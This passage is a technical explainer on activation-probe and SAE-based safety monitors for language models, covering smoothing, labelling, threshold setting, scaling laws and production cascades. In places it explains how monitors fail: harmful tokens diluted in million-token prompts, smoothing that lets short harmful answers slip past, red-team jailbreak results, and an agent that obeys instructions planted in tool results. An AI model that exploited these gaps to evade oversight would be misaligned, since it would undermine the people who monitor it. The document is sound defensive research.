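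### A running average at inference

To average over 16 tokens, a server has to store the last 16 scores for every answer in progress. Anthropic therefore uses an exponential moving average when the probe is running, which needs only one stored number. With a decay of 0.9, the update is

s_t = 0.9·s_(t−1) + 0.1·z_t

The 0.9 is an illustration, since Cunningham and colleagues don't give their constant. Suppose the average is −2 after a stretch of harmless text, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average goes above 0. One token scoring +8 lifts the average to 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1, and it starts to fall again with the next harmless token. A single token would have to score above 18 to trigger the alarm.

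If each token in a run scores only +3, the moving average rises to −1.5, −1.05, −0.65, −0.28 and then +0.05, crossing zero at the fifth token. The 16-token window would need seven such tokens to cross zero. The probe is trained with the window but runs with the moving average. Anthropic's researchers never tried training with the moving average, because the window worked well enough.

Smoothing delays detection by a few tokens. That hardly matters for a page of instructions, but a harmful answer can be a single name or temperature, and it could end before the average score has risen.

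Isolated spikes are a known problem for monitors that judge an exchange by its highest token score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that judges an exchange harmful only when several windows of text support that verdict. The probe improved detection at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines.

A detector can also score unfinished text without streaming training. The one in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains only on complete texts. During generation, it pools the activations of everything written so far, as it does for complete texts in training, and scores the text again.

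### Labels for passages

The weighted loss lets a probe ignore a harmless opening, but it doesn't identify the harmful tokens. A probe can satisfy a "harmful" label by giving any one passage a high score, even a harmless one. Labeling smaller pieces of text addresses this directly.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI measured how much this helps. Their monitor reads the activations of the company's Beam model during long sessions with software tools. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled each chunk under a policy on cyberattacks. The researchers then trained matched pairs of probes with a weighted loss like Anthropic's. One probe in each pair used the chunk labels, and the other used a single label for the whole session.

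The table gives the results for one pair. The measure is AUROC restricted to false positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5.

| What the probe had to rank | Chunk labels | One label per session |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 0.900 | 0.641 |
| The model's assistance | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| Whole sessions | 0.947 | 0.958 |

Two other pairs, trained at different learning rates, showed the same pattern. A single label per session is slightly better for picking out sessions to review, but it is a poor basis for stopping an answer at the right point. Half of these sessions were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and one label gives very little information about any particular token in a text that long, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary chats.

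Even with chunk labels, the timing of alerts varied. Alfano and colleagues set their final probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In 56% of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk. It came later in 28% and earlier in 10%, and the other 6% had no alert. The probe also flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of these flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed, so the true error rate is unclear.

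The final probe has no fixed smoothing. It uses a small recurrent network, which stores 128 numbers and updates each of them at every token:

s_t = (1 − g_t)·s_(t−1) + g_t·c_t

The network computes the candidate value c_t and the gate g_t from the current activation. A running average is the special case where g_t is always 0.1. A learned gate can be large at an alarming request and then stay near zero, so the request still affects the score much later. This probe scored 0.884 on chunks, while a small network that scored each token separately got 0.835.

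### Topic labels on live text

TopicScope, Mallagundla and Patel's topic monitor, is trained with a label for every token. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 conversations and mark where each of seven business topics begins and ends. They ran this finished text through Gemma 3 1B and 4B in prefill, took 150 SAE features from each of the last ten layers, and trained small detectors on the resulting 1,500 values per token. The detectors were a recurrent network, a convolutional network that reads the latest 379 tokens, and a transformer.

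The choice of features mattered more than the choice of detector. The recurrent network on the 4B model had an F1 of 87.4 out of 100, averaged over the topics, when it used the features with the largest total activation, and 96.4 when it used the features whose values differed most between topics.

They then ran the same detectors, unchanged, while Gemma wrote its own answers to 1,000 test prompts. These answers had not been labelled, so a token passed if the detector's label for it matched one of the prompt's topics. With features chosen by topic, or chosen afresh for every token, 90–98% of tokens passed. Random labels would have scored roughly 38%, because the average conversation covers 2.65 of the seven topics. A detector could also pass by repeating the prompt's topics without following the answer. The convolutional network's results are evidence against this, because it scored 90–95%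 even though its window excludes the prompt for most of the answer.

A stricter measure required every requested topic to receive at least a tenth of the answer. On the finished text, 95–99% of answers met this standard. On Gemma's own answers, 63–84% did with the better features. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the drop to Gemma, which tended to skip topics when a prompt asked for several. On single-topic prompts, the figure stayed near 100%. These measures don't measure whether a detector changes its label at the right token, which is the most important requirement for a streaming monitor.

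The detectors stayed fairly accurate when the researchers edited the answers. Inserting jokes, removing a topic or reordering the sections lowered F1 by at most 5 points. But the detectors have no "none of these" label, so they still assigned the jokes a topic, usually general news. Low confidence was a usable warning in most cases, although the convolutional network with features chosen token by token was about as confident on the jokes as on the real text.

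### What the SAE contributed

Mallagundla and Patel also trained the detectors on the raw activations of the same ten layers. The table compares raw activations with SAE features as inputs for Gemma 3 4B, with the SAE features chosen by how well they separate the topics. The sizes are in millions of parameters and include the part of the SAE that a running monitor needs.

| Detector | F1, SAE features | F1, raw activations | Size, SAE features | Size, raw activations |
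|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4 | 96.3 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| Convolutional | 95.5 | 97.5 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

On live text, detectors using raw activations did about as well overall as those using SAE features, so the SAE wasn't needed for accuracy. This fits the earlier comparisons with plain probes.

The SAE made the monitor smaller, because each detector reads 1,500 numbers per token instead of 25,600. The reduction is large for the recurrent network and modest for the other two. Picking new features for every token instead requires about 54,000 input columns and produces the largest detectors of all. The researchers didn't try compressing the raw activations first. Alfano and colleagues do this in their probe, reducing 5,120 numbers to 64, so the raw-activation detectors might also be made smaller.

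### Why a few encoder rows are cheap

A running monitor can load only the SAE encoder rows for the features it uses, because a JumpReLU encoder computes each feature separately. It doesn't need the decoder, since it never has to reconstruct the activation.

An activation in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, so 1,500 encoder rows contain 1,500 × 2,560 = 3.84 million weights. The ten complete SAEs contain 839 million weights, since each SAE has 16,384 features and each feature has an encoder row and a decoder column. The selected rows therefore have about 218 times fewer weights. Dropping the decoder reduces the number by a factor of 2, and dropping the unused features reduces it by a further factor of about 109.

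The amount of arithmetic also falls. With one multiplication and one addition for each weight, scoring takes about 7.7 million operations per token, roughly 0.1% of what a 4-billion-parameter model does. Running all ten encoders in full would take about 10%. A linear probe needs even fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 for one that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each.

Whether this shortcut works depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE has to compute every feature value to know which ones to keep, unless the developer replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold after training.

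A probe can slow a server down even though it does little arithmetic. In a test by Alfano and colleagues, the server held back each token until its score had arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to an extra processor cut the loss to 0.6%. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* gives a measured delay of less than 0.5% per token for the company's own probe.

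### Remembering an earlier warning sign

A running average with a decay of 0.9 loses half of any signal in about seven tokens. That is too short for some attacks. An AI agent may read a prompt injection in an email, work on something else for several hundred tokens, and only then follow the injected instruction to send money. Raising the decay to 0.999 would preserve the signal, but the average would then respond very slowly to anything new.

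Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid having to choose one speed. Their SAE gives every feature a memory of its own:

m_t = λ·m_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·f_t

Here f_t is the feature's value for the current token and m_t is its stored state. The update is the same running average as before, except that training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the stored states. Training raises a feature's λ if its past values help reconstruct later activations, and lowers it otherwise.

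Most features ended up fast, with a small λ, and tended to respond to local patterns such as the word "In" at the start of a sentence. A few were slow and responded to subjects such as cosmology across a passage. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one. But hundreds of stored states were nonzero at a time, even though only about 20 features were newly active on each token. The slow features were also harder to label: automated descriptions scored 0.79 for them and 0.89 for the fast ones.

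Luo and colleagues tested the SAE on recorded agent sessions in banking, travel and office work. They used harmless sessions and failed injections, in which the agent had read the malicious text without completing the attacker's task, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting a suspicious payment. They ran each session through Gemma 2 2B and trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, at points up to 350 tokens later.

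The fast features and the standard SAEs gave the clearest signal at the untrusted text itself. Their accuracy fell towards chance after that text, while the slowest 1% of features kept more of the signal. In a steering test, directions built from these slow features had the largest and most consistent effect on whether Gemma answered "yes" when asked if the session contained an injection.

The stored states may contribute less than this suggests. The highest λ among the slow Gemma features that the researchers list as examples is 0.918, at which a signal halves in about eight tokens. Such a feature can't carry a signal across 350 tokens unless it keeps reactivating. Luo and colleagues suggest that both storage and reactivation contribute. Reactivation would mean that the model's own activations still contained a trace of the injection, and a raw-activation probe trained at later positions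 might have found it too, but the experiment didn't include one.

The monitor was also a separate model reading the agent's transcript, so the test doesn't show whether the agent's own activations would contain the same lasting signal. A monitor built this way requires running a second language model over the whole session.

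## Thresholds, false alarms and the number of labels

Most of the comparisons so far rank monitors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare harmful exchanges are. But a company that runs a monitor has to pick one threshold, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common those exchanges are.

### One million exchanges, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates.

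| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The last column is the monitor's precision. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives it from Bayes' rule, which in this case gives

precision = s·b / (s·b + q·(1 − b))

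Here s is the share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches, q is its false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. When harm is rare, the result depends mainly on how q compares with b. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gets the same 47.4% for a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, because attacks are ten times as common in its example. The detector's AUROC would be the same at either base rate.

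The last row of the table is optimistic because raising the threshold to cut false alarms also lowers the number of harmful exchanges caught. If the stricter threshold caught only 60 of the 100 harmful exchanges, about 38% of the flags would be correct and the detector would miss the other 40.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson pointed out that a system for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand.

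Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the monitor does with the exchanges it flags. Blocking 1,000 harmless answers would annoy a lot of users, but if all 1,090 flagged exchanges go to a more careful second model, that model processes only about 0.1% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that this allows the first stage of a cascade to flag more traffic. A company can also limit some checks to places where harm is more common, which raises the base rate.

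### Equal AUROCs, unequal alarms

Two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.90 but catch very different shares of harmful items at a low false positive rate. The first might score 90% of harmful items above every harmless item and the remaining 10% below every harmless item, so it can catch 90% of harmful items without any false alarms. The second might score every harmful item above 90% of the harmless items but below the other 10%, so it catches nothing at any false positive rate under 10%.

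Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports on a real monitor much like the second one. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool results containing planted instructions, and a probe on its activations predicted whether it would carry them out, with an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. Gao set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, with up to ten attempts per case. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. Gao's main version of the probe, which read only the last token, detected two. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

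The results were better on two other tasks, recognising high-stakes inputs and predicting refusals. Monitors that combined activations with information from the text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 respectively, and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting. The activations helped, since the text-only versions caught 38% and 61%. But the AUROCs still overstate how well the combined monitors worked, because they missed 36% and 28% of positive cases at that setting.

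The monitor with the highest AUROC can also be worse than others at low false positive rates. On isolated requests about cyberattacks, the probe from Alfano and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.962, ahead of three language models that read the text (0.948 to 0.957). But the language models did better at false positive rates below 10%. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while the best language model at that setting, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 62% and flagged 0.27%. In the example of one million exchanges, those rates would mean about 20,000 false alarms for the probe and 2,700 for GLM. The comparison is rough because GLM's rate comes from two flags among 750 harmless requests, and those requests came from a test for needless refusals.

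### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

To aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer can score 100,000 harmless exchanges from ordinary traffic and set the threshold at the 101st highest score. If there are no ties, exactly 100 exchanges score above it. The developer needs harmful examples only afterwards, to measure how many of them the monitor catches at that threshold.

Raw traffic is a reasonable substitute for harmless traffic when the target false-alarm rate is 1%, because so little of it is harmful. It isn't reasonable at 0.01%, because that target allows only 100 flags per million exchanges, and the 100 harmful exchanges in the example would account for many of them. The threshold would end up too high, so somebody has to read the top-scoring exchanges and remove the harmful ones before setting it.

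There is also a minimum sample size. Gao uses a standard result for the number of independent harmless cases, n, needed to certify a threshold:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds it. With both at 5%, n is 59. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest of 59 harmless scores, the true false positive rate can exceed 5% only if all 59 cases missed the top 5% of harmless scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. With the same δ, certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

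The cases used to set a threshold have to be the same unit that the alarm interrupts, such as a message or a whole session. If a session includes n independent checks, each with a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per check, that is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Scores within a session are usually related, so the real figure tends to be lower, but a threshold set on single tokens or messages can still be badly wrong for whole sessions. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole sessions for this reason.

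A threshold can also be wrong because the traffic differs from the data used to set it. Gao's thresholds for 10% false alarms produced 19 to 20% on the test cases from the tool-using agent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% and 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions (hard negatives), but these flagged only 0.09% and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Hard negatives are useful for training a monitor, but they can make its false positive rate look too high, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends estimating precision from the harmless traffic that the detector will face. Even 0.09%, which was three sessions, would mean about 900 false alarms per million ordinary sessions.

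### Datasets that a word counter can solve

A developer planning a new monitor also needs to know how many labelled examples to collect. In October 2026, Wu and Wei set out to find a formula for this number, but most of the 26 public safety datasets they tried were unsuitable. On 14 of these, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but mostly ignores their order. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On seven of the 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room to measure improvement.

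*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports similar results for datasets of malicious prompts. Simple classifiers that counted words or short phrases had accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, close to those of probes.

A published AUROC of 0.99 on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm, because a bag-of-words classifier might do about as well. The score doesn't prove that the probe relies on words either. The formatting feature in Anthropic's bioweapons data was a similar shortcut, and finding it required an SAE. Running a bag-of-words classifier on the same data is much easier than using an SAE, and publishing its score next to the probe's would show readers how hard the test was.

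### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built their own datasets from what they call minimal pairs, which are matched pairs like the one about twenty-pound notes and stage money. Each dataset has up to a million training labels and a separate test set of 36,000 examples.

| Dataset | What the two examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth judgement | the subject and the sentence around it | the stated fact, such as which military branch someone served in |
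| Sycophancy | the user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | the content under review | the policy clause that applies to it |
| General harm | much of the request | the words that make it harmful, typically about seven |
| Jailbreak | one of 261 jailbreak prompts or encodings | the request inside it |
| Prompt injection | one of 65 pieces of planted text, such as an email | the request inside it |

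In one prompt-injection pair, one tool result contains a request for some clients' "account numbers" and the other a request for their "auction numbers". The words "client" and "numbers" appear in both, so a word-count classifier learns little from them.

Some surface clues remain. For example, Claude wrote the general-harm pairs and used "never" far more often in the harmful requests than in their harmless counterparts. The researchers tracked such words during the writing and edited many of the pairs afterwards, which roughly halved the imbalance for "never". An automated check also disagreed with a label in about 5% of the pairs, which the researchers kept.

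They then trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to one million labels. They tested their simple last-token probe and Anthropic's streaming probe.

### How error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei measure each probe by its error, E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the streaming probe's error follows a power law in the number of model parameters N, in billions:

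E(N) = A·N^(−α)

For truth judgement on the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The measured error falls from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Doubling model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so halving the error requires a model roughly 24 times as large. The error falls faster with size in the Qwen3.5 models, where each doubling multiplies it by 0.76, and more slowly in Ministral-3, where the factor is 0.93.

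A second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and falls towards the floor E(N) as the number of labels grows. The constant B, about 3,400 here, sets how quickly it falls. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the floor is about 0.095. The law gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Beyond that, more labels barely help. A larger model has a lower floor and, because of the √N, needs fewer labels to get close to it.

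The number of labels needed varies widely by task. The next table shows how many labels the streaming probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on two of the Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Truth judgement | not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | not reached | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | 220,000 | 88,000 |

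On the larger model, the number of labels required rises from 120 for general harm to 20,000 for jailbreaks. The two datasets use similar requests, so the increase comes from the text wrapped around the jailbreak requests. Even with a million labels, the probe doesn't reach an AUROC of 0.95 on jailbreaks. These AUROCs aren't estimates for live traffic, where few harmless messages are near-copies of harmful ones.

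### How well the laws predict a larger model

Laws fitted on small models are useful in practice if they predict results for the next larger model. For the error with the most labels, their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest known models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

A prediction error of 0.02 is large when the probe's own error is 0.06, so Wu and Wei also compared relative errors. The size law's predictions were within 25% of the measured value in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would do no better than the last. The laws are less accurate when labels are limited, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. Over whole learning curves, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured value.

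The laws were more reliable for choosing between probes. Fitted on models up to 14 billion parameters, they predicted that the streaming probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model, and it did so at 9,100. (The last-token probe's label law needs one extra constant.) Across 200 random combinations of model and label count, using the laws to choose gave the better probe, or one nearly as good, 82% of the time. Always switching at 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

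They also picked the more efficient way to reach a target error, either more labels or a larger model, in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for the next-best rule. In this test, the more efficient option is the one with the lower product of parameters and labels, which leaves out the price of labelling and the cost of serving a larger model.

### What the laws leave untested

The laws describe AUROC, but the million-exchange example shows that AUROC is not enough to judge a detector at a strict threshold. Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the share of harmful examples missed at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fit was about as close. But they fitted measurements they already had and didn't report forecasts for larger models. Their harmless examples are also near-copies of harmful ones, so a 1% false positive rate on them doesn't mean that 1% of ordinary harmless traffic would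 be flagged.

**Chat models.** The main results come from base models, but deployed monitors usually run on chat models. On the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe's error on truth judgement followed a similar power law. In all 56 comparisons, the error was lower than the base-model laws predicted, by 0.084 on average, so a developer would have to refit the constants for chat models. The researchers haven't tried the streaming probe on these models.

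The jailbreak dataset puts both requests in a pair in either the training set or the test set, but the two sets use the same collection of jailbreak prompts. The results therefore don't show how many labels a probe needs to handle jailbreak prompts that weren't in its training data.

With constants like those for truth judgement, the laws predict that a probe on a very large model will get most of its improvement from the first 10,000 labels. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on a model with 501 billion parameters, and the probe's accuracy was still rising at about one million labelled chunks. This doesn't refute the laws, because their probe is more complex, its training sessions are more varied, and chunks from the same session aren't independent. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't stop collecting labels just because the laws predict little further improvement.

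**Sparse features.** Every probe in the study uses raw activations, so the laws may not hold for SAE probes like those of Tillman and Mossing. The dictionary's size and sparsity would be extra variables. If the SAE discards part of the signal, the error might also stop falling at a higher level, even with more labels.

**Rare harms.** Half of the examples in these datasets are labeled harmful, so a million labels include 500,000 harmful examples. A developer worried about an obscure weapon may have only ten harmful examples. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this kind of imbalance in spam and honesty detection. When positive examples were very scarce, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two classes equal. Extra negative examples help with training, but ten positive examples are too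 few to measure how often the monitor misses harmful content. If a probe catches all ten, it could still miss up to about a quarter of future cases, at 95% confidence.

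## Monitors in production

A company with a trained probe and a threshold still has to decide what to do when a score crosses it. Three companies have described their choices in some detail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes on raw activations to look for dangerous requests. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses SAE features, but its monitor looks for personal data in users' messages, which isn't harmful content in the usual sense.

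| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Rakuten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | requests for help with cyberattacks | names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses |
| Model it reads | the Claude model that answers | the Gemini model that answers | a separate Llama 3.1 8B |
| Classifier's input | raw activations, all layers | raw activations, one middle layer | SAE features, one middle layer |
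| Text it covers | request and answer | request | request |
| After a flag | a second classifier, then a refusal | in tests, a verdict or a check by a language model | the personal data is filtered out |

The middle column describes published tests, because Kramár and colleagues give few details of the version that Google put into service.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were language models that checked requests and answers separately. Their training data came from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow, for example, college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%.

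The newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, with the smoothing described earlier.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
3. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is

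z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the final threshold is 0 and a question about vaccine side effects scores +1 on the probe and −3 on the classifier. The combined score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, so the answer continues. The probe's false alarm led to some extra computation, but the user never notices it.

A miss at the first stage is more serious, because the second classifier never sees the exchange. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5% overall. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough that the probe also escalates many harmless exchanges.

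Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions without blocking any answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated. These figures don't show how many of the exchanges it would have refused were harmful.

### Where the savings came from

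The table compares this system with three earlier designs, all built from text classifiers. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, where each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
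|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. The text-only cascade already used 5.4 times less compute, and much of its improvement came from a newer second-stage model and a faster pipeline. Replacing the cascade's first stage with a probe then cut compute by a further factor of 8.

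That factor follows from simple arithmetic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cost of a cascade is

cost = c + r

where c is the cost of the first stage and r is the share of exchanges it escalates. In the text-only cascade, the first model was about a third the size of the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic, so the cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. More than three-quarters of this went on the first stage, which had to read everything. A probe costs almost nothing and escalated 5.5%, which gives about 0.055. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe on all layers.

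Anthropic estimates that the full system would add about 1% extra computation when guarding Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model, since the same second classifier would make up a smaller share of the computation.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", 87% below the original classifiers' 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries refused, and their version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. On these figures, the main benefit of adding a probe was that the system needed less computation.

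The first stage of a cascade can work without reading activations, as in OpenAI's cascade for biological risks. Cunningham and colleagues describe that first stage as a fast topic classifier that sends content related to biology to a second system, which uses more compute, for closer examination. Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to obtain forbidden help, so in principle it can pass an ordinary biology question without a second check.

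### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic asked red-teamers to find a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single strategy that works across a whole set of dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

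This was the lowest rate of any system in the table, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the test questions and payments between some rounds. Determined adversaries can sometimes evade monitors of this kind, whether the monitors read text or activations.

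### Why two kinds of classifier work better together

In a more controlled comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tested every classifier on the same recorded attacks, roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges that Anthropic also used to test its training methods. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe, this time on Claude Sonnet 4, missed fewer attacks than the smaller of the two text classifiers and slightly more than the one built on Haiku 4.5.

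Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement, even though it took more compute. To find out why, the researchers measured how similarly each pair ranked the attacks. The rankings were less similar for the probe and the Haiku classifier than for the two text classifiers, which suggests that the first pair more often made mistakes on different exchanges.

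A simple model shows why this helps. If the errors in two scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging the scores multiplies the variance by

(1 + ρ)/2

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.4, it removes 30%. (These correlations are illustrative.)

The experiment doesn't establish why the errors differ. Training data probably isn't the reason, because the probe was trained on a subset of the same exchanges, with labels from another text classifier. A more likely reason is that both text classifiers have to infer an exchange's meaning from its words, so they may well misclassify the same passages, whereas the probe uses what the guarded model has already computed while producing the answer.

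The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which can make results look better than they are. Weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked nearly as well, so this probably matters little here. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block answers by itself.

### Gemini and the million-token prompt

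Google DeepMind's probes had to handle much longer inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens, enough to fit several codebases in one prompt. They trained mostly on short prompts because storing and loading the activations of long ones takes a lot of computing resources. Their short attack examples had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000.

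The simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

Averaging scores across all tokens can hide harmful content in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. With 900 other tokens, the average is −0.4. With 900,000, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 average for a prompt with nothing harmful in it.

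An attention probe has the same problem, but only at longer prompt lengths. If it gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight in the short prompt, and the score is about +4.9. In the long prompt they have only 4%, and the score falls to −0.7.

### Two ways to stop the dilution

The first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

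score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation for token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each v_h is a learned direction. In the example, a MultiMax probe with one direction would score the request at +5 no matter how much other text surrounded it.

The drawback of taking a maximum is that extra tokens can raise it but never lower it, so a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to cause a false alarm. The main MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 directions flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

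Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest one:

v̄_t = Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j

score = max_t v̄_t

Both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t, v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is its attention weight. Text outside the window can't dilute the average, and an isolated high score has less influence unless its token has most of the attention weight in the window.

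The next table compares these probes with Gemini models that classified the prompts using written instructions. The final column shows a weighted error over nine test sets. It counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
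|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
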